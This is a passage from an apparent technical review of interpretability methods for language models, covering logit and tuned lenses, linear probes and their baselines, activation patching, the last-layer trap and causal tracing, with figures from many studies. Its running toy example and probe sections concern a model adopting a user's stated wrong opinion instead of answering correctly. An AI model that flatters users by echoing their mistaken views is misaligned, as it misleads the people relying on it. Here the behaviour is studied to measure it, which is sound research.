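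The way the tuned lens is trained explains much of why it predicts frequent tokens in early layers. If a state contained no information about the next token, the lens would make the same prediction every time. The prediction that minimises the average KL divergence is then the average of the model's final predictions, and its top token is the most common one. The lens can therefore be expected to predict frequent tokens in early layers if the states there contain little that it can use, whether or not the model is guessing anything.

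Gupta and colleagues considered the related objection that the training favours frequent tokens. They argue that such a bias would appear at all layers, because all the lenses have the same training objective. This argument is weak, because a lens needs to fall back on averages only at layers where the state is uninformative. Their experiment is better evidence. They trained a new lens in which the word "the" counted a thousand times less, and "the" was still the second most common early prediction. The lens might have learned to predict it from similar words such as "a", but the result suggests that the early states themselves lead to predictions of frequent words.

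The guesses are also more accurate than guesses based only on word frequency. "The" makes up 4–5% of the text, so always guessing it would probably be wrong more than nine times in ten, compared with eight in ten for these guesses. Even the first layer has access to the current word, which helps predict the next one.

In the same early layers, the plain lens instead shows mostly rare tokens, probably because it cannot decode these states and most of the vocabulary is rare. Early readings that change from common words to rare ones when one switches lenses are poor evidence of what the model is doing. Readings are also suspect if a lens shows the same few tokens for unrelated prompts.

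### Top tokens that settle in order

After the top token has settled, later layers keep changing the rest of the ranking. *Looking Beyond the Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) applied the plain lens to 60,000 tokens of news text in GPT-2 XL and recorded when each place in the ranking stopped changing. The places tended to settle in order. In one example, "toy" settled in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46. The analysis covers only tokens whose first place had settled by 85% of the network's depth, so that enough layers remained for the other places to settle.

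Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model works through a series of tasks, deciding on the first token, then the second, and so on. But they also found a weaker form of this ordering in a GPT-2 XL with random weights, which has learned no tasks. They conclude that the effect comes from the architecture.

A simpler explanation, without separate tasks, may be enough. In a long list of scores, the gaps are usually widest at the top. If the high end of the list thins out exponentially, for example, the average gap between places k and k + 1 is proportional to 1/k, so the gap between first and second is on average twice the gap between second and third. If each layer's changes are small compared with these gaps, the lower places will keep changing after first place has settled.

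An experiment in *Looking Beyond The Top-1* appears to support the task theory. It used pairs of positions in the same text where the model predicts the same token but the prediction settles at different layers, such as 25 and 40. Copying the layer 25 state from the first position into the next layer at the second usually made the second prediction settle there. Copying a state from before the first prediction had settled almost never did. Part of this result follows from the definition of settling, because a settled state already ranks the final token first, and copying the whole state copies that ranking too.

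The lower places matter in practice because many systems sample from several top tokens instead of always taking the first. When the model's first choice was wrong, its second choice was right 32% of the time if that second choice had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17% of the time if it was decided only in the last layer. Lioubashevski and colleagues prefer the plain lens for studying these places, because a tuned lens that closely matches the final prediction could hide how they change.

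### The hard decision layer

*The Hard Decision Layer* makes a stronger claim, that each model has a fixed layer at which it commits to an answer. The paper tested Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Granite 3.3 2B and Mistral 7B on 100 questions from each of four datasets, all with four options labelled A to D. For every layer, it used the plain lens to rank the four letters and averaged the rank of the option that the model would finally choose. The hard decision layer is the one with the steepest fall in this average:

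argmax over l of [ r(l−1) − r(l) ],

where r(l) is the average rank after layer l.

For Qwen, the layer was number 25 of 36 on all four datasets. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, accuracy rose from 0.26, about chance, to 0.87. The answer Qwen eventually chose had an average rank of 1.01 at that layer, so it already ranked first for 99 of the 100 questions.

| Model and dataset | Layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy | Average rank of final choice at the layer |
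|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 25 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 1.09 |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 18 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 1.52 |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 18 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.97 |
| Llama, SuperGPQA | 23 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 1.58 |

The paper's figures for Llama contradict its claim that the ranking of the options remains stable beyond this layer. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the option that Llama finally chose still had an average rank of 1.97 at layer 18, with a standard deviation of 1.05. Since ranks can only be 1 to 4, these figures imply that a different option ranked first on roughly 47 to 61 of the 100 questions. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 0.41 to 0.32 after its hard decision layer, so later layers must have turned some right answers into wrong ones.

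This is possible because the definition uses only the steepest fall in average rank, regardless of what happens afterwards. It also gives a layer for any model whose average rank falls at all, including one whose output is determined gradually.

The average rank can jump even if most questions don't change. Llama's average rank on MMLU-Pro fell by 0.75 at layer 18, from 2.72 to 1.97. Among 100 questions, this could happen if 75 each moved up one place, or if 25 moved from last place to first while the rest stayed where they were. The average can also hide sudden changes. If 100 questions each jumped in a single layer, but their jumps were spread evenly over 20 layers, the average would decline smoothly. To see how individual questions changed, one has to compute the settling layer for each question and plot how these layers are distributed.

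The paper suggests that one could remove the layers after the hard decision layer, up to 43.75% of the network for Llama, without losing accuracy on multiple-choice tests. But according to its own lens readings, stopping at that layer would reduce Llama's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 0.80 to 0.63. The suggestion is more plausible for Qwen.

### Label formats and later overwriting

Even in Qwen, layer 25 may be where the answer takes the form of a letter instead of where the model decides. Changing only the labels on questions from QASC, a science dataset, gave these accuracies:

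| Labels | Qwen before layer 25 | Qwen after | Qwen final | Llama before layer 18 | Llama after | Llama final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| i, ii, iii, iv | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

With letters, almost all of Qwen's improvement came at layer 25. With Roman numerals, 20 percentage points of the improvement came after that layer, although the questions were the same and the final accuracy was slightly higher. Llama was well above chance before layer 18 with either kind of numeral, but not with letters.

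The lens can also miss an answer that appears in a different form. *The Hard Decision Layer* counts only the exact labels and acknowledges that a middle layer might favour "b" or "second" instead. Gupta and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B sometimes ranked a lowercase letter among the top options, so their measure of when the model had gathered all the valid options gave a layer that was too late. Repeating the test with another set of labels and adding up the probabilities of equivalent tokens will reveal most such problems.

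Later layers can also overwrite an answer that was already readable. Belrose and colleagues gave models prompts with incorrectly labelled examples. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the tuned lens's accuracy peaked in an earlier layer and fell to chance by the last one. Reporting only the settling layer would miss this, so it is best to plot the scores of both candidate answers at every layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, also takes readings between the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. This helps show which part suppressed the correct answer. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) provides software that takes such readings in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

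An early lead for the right answer may also be a coincidence. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, the middle layers of Pythia 6.9B had some bias towards option A, and when classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the model favoured "positive" on average until the last layer. If the right answer happens to be A and the model finally chooses C, the lens will seem to show that the model found the right answer and then replaced it. If the options are shuffled and the early lead stays with the letter A instead of moving with the right answer, the lead is only a bias.

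Finally, a lens may not show the answer at layers where the state already affects it. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, subtracted the average state for prompts without worked examples from the average for prompts with them. Adding the resulting vector at the final position made models perform tasks such as naming a word's opposite. This worked best at layers 2 to 8, whereas the plain lens showed the answers only at layers 28 to 32. In 14 cases the vector worked but the lens failed, and a learned correction fixed only 1 of them. However, this correction could only rescale and shift each number in the state, while the full tuned lens can also combine them.

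The main comparison somewhat disadvantages the lens, because Nadaf applied it to prompts without the added vector, where the model may not have been computing the answer at all. But in Llama and Gemma, the lens readings on these tasks barely changed when the vector was added. For the same reason, *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) treats a readable answer only as evidence of what a state represents, and tests the state's effect separately. It uses the lens on models that run the same layers repeatedly.

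## Checking whether hidden states hold more than the output shows

A lens misses information that the unembedding would not turn into a token, such as the opinion after layer 2 of the toy model. A probe would find this information because it learns from labelled examples which direction in the hidden state corresponds to a property. But a probe can also learn patterns unrelated to the property, so its accuracy means little without several comparisons.

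### Training one probe per layer

Most probes are logistic regressions, which estimate the probability that a property holds as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h(l) + c)),

where w has one weight for each number in the state and c is a constant. The researcher fits a separate w and c for each layer and leaves the model itself unchanged.

For the user's opinion, the label is 1 if the prompt states the wrong opinion and 0 otherwise. Labelling prompts by the model's answer would be a different experiment, but the two are easy to confuse if the model nearly always agrees with the user. The data should therefore include prompts where the user states the wrong opinion but the model answers correctly.

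Training and test prompts should cover different topics. If most of the wrong opinions in the data concern medicine, a probe can score well by detecting medical prompts. Both prompts of a pair, and any paraphrases of them, should also be on the same side of the split. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) did this in *What do your logits know?*, where they probed models that answer questions about images. They kept all the questions about an image, and all the blurred copies of it, on the same side of the split so that no probe could succeed by recognising an image from its training.

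The hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 entries, so a linear probe can almost always separate 1,000 training prompts perfectly, even if the labels are random. Only accuracy on new prompts is informative, and a penalty on large weights helps to limit overfitting. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) divided their questions into ten parts and used each part in turn to test a probe trained on the other nine. They chose the penalty each time by splitting only the nine training parts again, so the test questions never influenced it.

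Picking the best layer can also inflate the result. Suppose that none of 32 layers contains the property, and that each probe's accuracy on 100 test prompts varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If these errors were independent, the best layer would score about 60% on average. Neighbouring layers have similar states, so the real inflation is smaller, but it is still best to choose the layer on one set of prompts and report its accuracy on another. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, shortlisted layers using one random starting point for the probe and took the final results from seven others. This protects against picking a layer because of a lucky starting point, but not because of chance patterns in the data. Carmichael checked for those with a separate test set, on which the scores differed by an average of 4.3% across 12 models.

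### Baselines for a probe

If 80% of the labels are the same, a probe can reach 80% accuracy by always predicting that label. Many papers therefore report the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

A second baseline is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels. If it still does better than chance on new prompts, the procedure is flawed, for example because the training and test sets share duplicates. Carmichael trained probes to predict GPT-2's error on each token. With real labels, the probe's scores had a correlation of 0.292 with that error, after adjusting for the model's confidence. With shuffled labels, the average correlation over ten attempts was 0.014.

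Training the same kind of classifier on the input alone tests whether the model contributed anything beyond the words of the prompt, which shuffling cannot show. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, trained theirs on the average of all the token embeddings, taken before any layer had processed them. Averaging is necessary because the embedding at the final position represents only the last token.

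An input-only classifier should identify the user's opinion very well, since the prompt states it. Anything the probe reveals about the opinion could then be learned by reading the prompt, but the probe can still show at which layer the opinion reaches the final position. Comparing the probe with an input-only classifier matters more for properties that the prompt doesn't state, such as whether the model is about to make a mistake.

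### Information that the model does not use

In the toy model, a probe for the opinion does no better than chance on the state after layer 1, but from layer 2 onward it is always correct with a positive weight on b. It would be just as accurate in the variant where layer 3 doesn't use b, even though the opinion doesn't affect the answer there, because the probe is trained only on states and labels, and neither depends on whether later layers use b.

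Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, looked for this situation in small transformers, with two layers and one attention head each, trained on sequences of nested brackets. After "([{", for example, the only valid closing bracket is "}", because the most recently opened bracket must close first. To predict a closing bracket, the model needs the type of the last bracket that is still open, but not the number of open brackets (the depth) or how far apart two brackets are in the nested structure (the distance).

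The models reached 98–100% accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart. Probes on the hidden state after the second layer recovered depth with a correlation of 0.67 and distance with a correlation of 0.35. A probe for the type of the last open bracket was right every time.

To test whether the model used depth and distance, Sharma and colleagues removed the directions the probes had found, replacing each state h with h − P·h, where P projects onto those directions. They compared this with removing the same number of random directions. To test whether it used the last open bracket, they instead blocked the second layer's attention from the closing position to that bracket, and compared this with blocking attention to a random position.

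| Intervention | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Random comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 2 distance directions | 0.0 | −19.7 |
| Remove 8 distance directions | −1.5 | −48.5 |
| Remove 16 distance directions | −31.6 | −62.5 |
| Block attention to the last open bracket | −96.7 | −1.4 |

The distance probe's squared errors were larger than those from always guessing the average distance. Removing its directions may therefore have had little effect because they held little information about distance. Depth is a better example because, in four harder versions of the task, the probe accounted for 71–89% of the variation in depth, yet removing its directions had no effect on accuracy.

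The model does use these directions earlier in its computation, however. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the vectors that the second layer compares to compute its attention weights, the weight on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, out of a maximum of 1. The two results are compatible because the probes read the state after the last layer, and removing something there can't affect attention that has already taken place. A negative result from an intervention at one place therefore doesn't rule out that the model used the information earlier.

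Another training run produced a model that was about as accurate but used attention in its first layer, rather than its second, to find the matching bracket. Input–output testing would hardly have distinguished this model from the others.

### Probes that beat prompting

Supporters of internal access often point to cases where a probe finds information that the model doesn't give when asked. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap of this kind. The task was to rank passages from Latin sermons by how closely they paralleled a given passage in style and meaning. Probes on Llama 3 hidden states reached a mean average precision of 0.93, where 1 means that all the true parallels come first. Llama models prompted with the task scored 0.17 to 0.18.

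But a baseline that used only the distance between passages in the text scored 0.98, because parallel passages usually stand close together. Adding hidden states to this baseline barely improved the score. The prompts listed the candidates in shuffled order to hide this clue, so the probe may have succeeded by using information that the prompted model didn't have. In a second task, matching whole stories with similar plots, probes and prompts both scored about 0.35. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82 on the stories and 0.90 on the sermons from prompts alone, so a small model's low prompted score can also reflect difficulty following the instructions.

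*Revealing economic facts* (2025) gives better support. In it, a linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen known values often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. Some of the advantage could come from the known values, which give the linear model examples of typical figures. However, estimates learned from other statistics, with no known values for the one in question, were also more accurate than the written answers.

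The size of such an advantage also depends on how one gets the model's own answer. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) had models read a question followed by one candidate answer, and recorded the state at the last token, about two-thirds of the way up the network. They computed the average difference between the states for right and wrong answers on fifty questions with known answers. On a new question, they chose the candidate whose state pointed furthest in the direction from wrong to right. On a set of science questions, this raised accuracy from 46% to 59% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 48% to 80% for Qwen2.5 7B.

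The lower figures came from cloze scoring, which adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each candidate answer and divides by the answer's length. The prompt for cloze scoring doesn't list the alternatives together, whereas an exam-style prompt lists them all with letters, and one compares the scores of the letters. A gain over cloze scoring therefore doesn't show that the information is missing from the output, because a better prompt might make it appear there.

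The direction also didn't help when a model wrote its own answers. On general-knowledge questions, using it to choose among five of the model's answers gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for taking the model's default answer. Perfect choices among the five would have given 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the format, since the model's answers were longer and more varied than the ones they had used to compute the direction.

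The largest gains came on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, but they may be partly specific to that test. A direction computed from TruthfulQA questions improved three small models by 38 to 45 points over cloze scoring, while one computed from science questions improved them by 5 to 13. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that models represent several kinds of correctness separately. Alternatively, fifty examples may be enough to learn how the test's false answers are worded. A classifier given only the answers' words would help decide between these explanations.

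### What the logits lose

A single "yes" obviously contains less information than a state with thousands of numbers. Fedzechkina and colleagues measured where the difference goes. They showed three models pictures of simple objects and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained probes to recover other facts about the picture from the model's states and from its scores for the first word of the answer. These are the results for Qwen3-VL 8B:

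| What the probe reads | Colour of the object | Shape | Size | Average error in the number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 12% | 33% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Best hidden state | 85% | 100% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer | 62% | 93% | 81% | 1.13 |
| Final logits for "yes" and "no" | 14% | 37% | 56% | 1.78 |
| About 70 final logits | 85% | 98% | 81% | 1.27 |
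| About 550 final logits | 85% | 100% | 87% | 0.84 |

The scores for "yes" and "no" contain almost nothing about the object's colour or shape, but a probe can predict its colour from about 70 logits as well as from the best hidden state. The logits preserve less information about the rest of the picture, though 550 of them still contain much of it. When Fedzechkina and colleagues gave the probe only the top 20 logits for each answer, the limit some commercial services set, accuracy fell to about 48% for colour and 64% for shape, still well above guessing.

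This is expected, because the unembedding matrix turns a few thousand numbers into perhaps 100,000 logits. Unless the matrix is degenerate, one can calculate the normalised last state from the complete list of logits, so the list contains all the information in that state. Most of the information loss comes from looking at only a few logits.

Asking a different question can also recover information missing from an answer. The answer to "Is there a sphere?" doesn't give the sphere's colour, but asking "What colour is the sphere?" might reveal it. The experiment shows that hidden states contain more information than a single answer does. Showing that they contain more than input–output testing can find would require comparing them with the answers to many well-chosen questions.

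### Predicting a model's mistakes

Whether an answer is correct is a harder test for probes, because one can't simply ask for the information and trust the reply. Probes do predict mistakes, but the model's confidence predicts them too. Carmichael measured how much of a probe's success remains after controlling for confidence, using a partial correlation. With one control variable, this is

r(x,y | z) = [ r(x,y) − r(x,z)·r(y,z) ] / √( (1 − r(x,z)²)(1 − r(y,z)²) ),

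where x is the probe's score, y the model's error on the next token and z the model's confidence. If x and y have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with z, the partial correlation is only about 0.22.

In GPT-2, the probe's correlation with the error was 0.514. Controlling for the top token's probability and the length of the state reduced it to 0.289, a drop of 44%. This was the smallest drop among 14 models. The average drop was 60.3%, and the largest was 75.8%.

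The model computes its confidence from its hidden states, so a probe in a middle layer may be detecting confidence before it reaches the output. That would be a real finding about where the information is located, but it wouldn't show that the hidden states hold information missing from the output.

Carmichael also applied a stricter control by training a small neural network to predict errors from GPT-2's last-layer states. When its predictions were controlled for as well, the probe at layer 8 of 12 still had a partial correlation of 0.14. With only the first set of controls, the partial correlation varied greatly between models. It was 0.313 in Mistral 7B but only 0.093 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same number of layers and heads and states of the same size. No layer of the Llama model had a much higher one, so a failed probe in one model is weak evidence about another.

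*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures how much hidden states improve an error detector that already uses information from the output. On multiple-choice questions, adding them raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On questions about whether certain identifiers exist in a database, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004. All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero. The database gains were small partly because a detector using only the identifier already reached an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen, which left little room for improvement.

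The prompt alone can also predict correctness nearly as well as hidden states do. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most 3 percentage points over the best baseline that used only features of the question, which was within the noise. The paper contrasts correctness with refusal, which the model decides itself, so its late states must encode that decision. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, and the model may not represent it. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, likewise found that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned. False answers based on misleading associations from training had states much like those of true answers, while false answers with no such basis were easier to detect.

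### Probes on another model's states

If a probe detects something private to a model, it should work better on that model's states than on another's. Ashuach and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes to predict whether one model, such as Llama, would answer a question correctly, using either its own states or those of another model given the same question. On factual questions, the other models' states worked about as well as the model's own for two of the three models, and on maths problems they worked as well for all three.

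One reason is that the models succeed or fail together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so a sign that Gemma will answer correctly is also a good sign that Llama will. Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all the questions but compared them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, a model's own states consistently predicted its correctness better than another model's states did for factual questions, but still not for maths.

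With the larger Qwen3 32B added to the comparison, Llama's own states had no advantage on the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA as a whole. On the questions where the models disagreed, they had a small advantage of 0.018 in AUROC, averaged over layers. This advantage was absent in the early layers, became reliable at around layers 10 to 15, and grew with depth. This fits the idea that a model's private information comes from retrieving particular facts, although the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses that information.

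### Reports and descriptions of hidden states

Some researchers have asked models to report on their own hidden states, which would make the information available without a probe. In one experiment, a model sees example sentences with labels derived from its own hidden states and has to predict the label of a new sentence. Llama 3.1 8B does this well above chance. But Singh and colleagues found that classifiers given only the averaged embeddings did about as well when the labels came from the main directions of variation in the states.

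In another version, the labels came from a probe trained to recognise unethical behaviour, so the model could succeed by judging the ethics of each sentence. When Singh and colleagues trained the probe on random labels instead, the model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always giving the most common answer. This removes the main evidence that the model has access to its hidden states, but it doesn't prove that the model has no access, because a random rule is also harder to learn from a few examples.

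A related method has a language model describe a hidden state in words. The description can seem to reveal something new when it only restates the prompt. Ashuach and colleagues cite earlier work in which descriptions often drew on the describing model's own knowledge, and in which the method passed its usual tests even without access to the hidden states. The obvious control is to give the describing model only the prompt and see whether its description gets worse.

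Keeping the prompt fixed is the cleanest way to rule it out as an explanation. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, added a vector representing a concept to the state at one of ten marked tokens and asked the model which token they had changed. The text was the same every time, so a classifier reading only the text could do no better than 10%. Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B named the right token in 54%, 44% and 66% of cases, respectively. These figures are for concepts that worked best in earlier trials, and Llama also reported a change in 37% of the runs where there was none.

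At the final position, the location of the change abruptly became readable at layer 24 in Qwen, 17 in Llama and 29 in Gemma. A few layers earlier, the states already differed depending on whether the model would report any change. Here the hidden states clearly contained something the prompt did not, but only because the researchers had put it there. In ordinary use, everything in the states comes from the prompt and the weights.

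## Replacing or removing states to test what causes the output

Researchers can test whether a hidden state affects the output by changing that state while the model is running. This is more direct than using a probe, which can find information that the model never uses, or a lens, which can miss a state that already affects the answer. The new state usually comes from another run of the same model. Researchers also remove whole layers, which is cruder but needs only one prompt.

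### Activation patching and the recovery score

Activation patching, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe it in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, starts with a pair of prompts, a source that provides the new state and a target that receives it.

1. Run the model on the source prompt and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the target prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the target prompt again, but overwrite the state at one layer and position with the saved one. Let the remaining layers compute as usual.
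4. Repeat step 3 for every layer and position of interest.

The recovery score is the share of the difference between the two runs that the patch transfers:

recovery = (patched − target) / (source − target),

where each term is a logit difference. A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that the target run now favours the source's answer as strongly as the source run did.

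In the toy model, the source is the plain prompt, with a logit difference of 8, and the target is the opinion prompt, with a logit difference of −8. After layer 1, the two runs have the same state at the final position, so patching there has no effect and layer 2 still brings in the opinion. Patching after layer 2 changes b from 1 to 0. Layer 3 then adds 2 instead of −2, and the logit difference becomes 8. The recovery score is (8 + 8) / (8 + 8) = 1, and it stays at 1 for patches after layers 3 and 4.

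| Final-position state replaced after | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twin, whose layer 3 reads the prompt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third model, whose layer 4 reads the prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No input–output test could tell these models apart, but their recovery scores differ.

The score becomes unstable if the two prompts have similar outputs. If their logit differences are only 0.2 apart, an irrelevant change of 0.1 counts as 50% recovery. Using prompt pairs for which the model's answer clearly reverses avoids this problem.

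A patch can also raise the recovery score by damaging the model's computation. If it wiped out *a* in the opinion run, the logit difference would rise from −8 to 0, giving a recovery score of 0.5 even though neither answer would be ahead. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking each answer's score separately. Patching in a state from an unrelated prompt is another useful control.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to other measures, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends it, partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer. Probabilities can make a gradual change look sudden. When they patched GPT-2 medium on "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", a modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 became a jump in the probability of "Paris". The rank of "Paris" jumped around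 layer 15 and barely moved elsewhere. Someone using only one of these measures might have reported a single decisive layer.

### The last-layer trap

After the last layer, only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain, and the next token depends on the final position alone. Replacing the whole state there must therefore reproduce the source's output. The patched value equals the source value, so the recovery score is

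(source − target) / (source − target) = 1

for every model and every prompt pair with different outputs. A perfect score after the last layer of a 32-layer model is no evidence that layer 32 did anything.

The start of the curve is also fixed if both prompts have the same length and end in the same token. Their embeddings at the final position are then identical, so a patch before layer 1 must score 0. The curve therefore has to rise from 0 to 1, and only the layers where it rises are informative.

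Suppose the score rises from 0 after layer 11 to 1 after layer 12. Patching after layer 11 gives layer 12 the source's state at the final position. If layer 12 took in no information from other positions that differed between the runs, it would output the same state there as in the source run, and the score would already be 1. Layer 12 must therefore have brought the decisive difference to the final position through attention. In real models the score can rise over many layers, so it is best to show the whole curve and mark where it first clearly exceeds the control.

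Replacing the states at all positions at once would not help find the layer. Together, those states determine everything that follows, so the score would be 1 at every layer.

The rise in the score shows the layer at which the information enters the state, which can be earlier than the layer that uses it to choose an answer. In the original toy model, the score reaches 1 at layer 2, but neither answer is ahead until layer 3. Patching a and b separately distinguishes the two steps. After layer 2, replacing only b restores the right answer and replacing only a has no effect. After layer 3, replacing only a restores it and replacing only b has no effect, because layer 3 has converted the opinion in b into a preference in a.

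In a real model, nobody knows in advance which directions play the roles of a and b. Distributed Alignment Search learns them by training a change of coordinates so that replacing a few of the new coordinates produces the answer that a hypothesis about the model predicts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines this method.

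### What each direction of patching shows

Copying the plain state into the opinion run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying the opinion state into the plain run tests whether the plain state was necessary to keep it. In the toy model, both directions give the same scores. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that this is not true in general, because components can work together or replace one another. Suppose that two attention heads contribute to the right answer:

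| Patch to one head | Both heads are needed | Either head is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Restore it in the run with the wrong answer | No effect | Right answer returns |
| Disturb it in the run with the right answer | Right answer is lost | No effect |

An investigator who patches in only one direction can miss both heads. The right-hand column shows the same problem as the French stamp and the Lyon address, but here the redundancy is inside the model.

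Restoring a single component can bring back an output even when other components helped produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the investigator replaces both words with random ones and then restores components one at a time, only restoring the neuron brings back "Prize". Disturbing components in the original run instead reveals the neuron, the head and the embeddings of both words. Restoring the neuron is enough because its saved value already contains the results of the earlier steps, which is also why a late hidden state scores well when restored.

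### Testing heads and attention links

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest first replacing whole states at each layer and position, then only the update from one attention or feed-forward block, and then the output of a single head. Comparing the effects of replacing a state and replacing an update helps show whether a layer added the information or received it. If replacing the state after layer 12 has a large effect but replacing layer 12's update has none, the relevant information was already present before layer 12.

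Researchers can test an attention link by blocking it, as Sharma and colleagues did in their bracket experiment. This means setting the weight from one position to another to zero in a single layer or head. In the toy model, blocking layer 2's link to the opinion restores the right answer.

Testing links between components requires a more selective method called path patching, which sends the replaced output to only one later component. Suppose head A affects the answer and head B reads A's output. B might pass A's signal on, or A might affect the answer directly while B only strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching of A changes the answer in both cases. Sending the patched signal directly to the output, bypassing B, changes the answer only in the second case.

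Csordás and colleagues applied a similar idea to whole layers. They removed one layer's update from the input of a single later layer and measured how much the later layer's own update changed. In Llama 3.1 70B, the direct effects on later tokens came from a few scattered pairs of layers. The two layers in a pair were not always close together, so a layer can use information written by one far below it.

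### Causal tracing

An influential early use of patching was causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Instead of a second prompt, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name. They then restored one original state at a time and computed its indirect effect,

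P(answer, with noise and one restored state) − P(answer, with noise).

Over 1,000 facts, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state after layer 15 at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. Restoring only the output of feed-forward blocks at this token recovered a peak of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention blocks. The researchers proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject and that attention later copies the result to the final position.

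They also found strong effects in the last layers at the final position, which they called "unsurprising" because the model computes its output from the last layer's state at that position. The effect at the subject was informative because the method does not guarantee it.

The layer that causal tracing finds can depend on the wording of the prompt. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, traced "Paris" in GPT-2 XL with three sentences about the Eiffel Tower:

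| Prompt | Layer found |
|---|---|
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

For the Space Needle, two wordings gave layers 14 and 18, although "Seattle" was already among the logit lens's top ten tokens at layers 2 and 3. These examples are hand-picked, but they show that a single trace does not identify a fixed location for a fact.

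The stated layer can also be less precise than it looks, because researchers often restore the feed-forward outputs of several neighbouring layers together. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) note this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, and restored five layers at a time in their own experiments. The amount of noise matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda say that the model can still find the right answer without any restored states if the noise is slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used. They recommend using a second prompt instead of noise, because it lets the investigator choose exactly what changes.

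### Swapping a state at an earlier position

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) asked three 32-layer models questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the state of "Italy" with the state of "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" when they replaced the state in the lower layers, but still answered "Rome" when they replaced it in the top third. This result seems at first to contradict the last-layer trap.

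The results are compatible because Ben-Artzy and Schwartz swapped the state at the country's position, not the final one. The state of "Italy" can affect the next token only if attention in a later layer uses it. By the top third of the network, the final position seems to have already received the relevant information from "Italy", so changing the state of "Italy" no longer affects the output. No attention follows the last layer, so a swap there at any position before the final one must score 0.

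The toy model shows the same exchange if the plain prompt has a neutral token in place of the opinion:

| State replaced after | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, at the opinion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original, at the final position | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twin, at the opinion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
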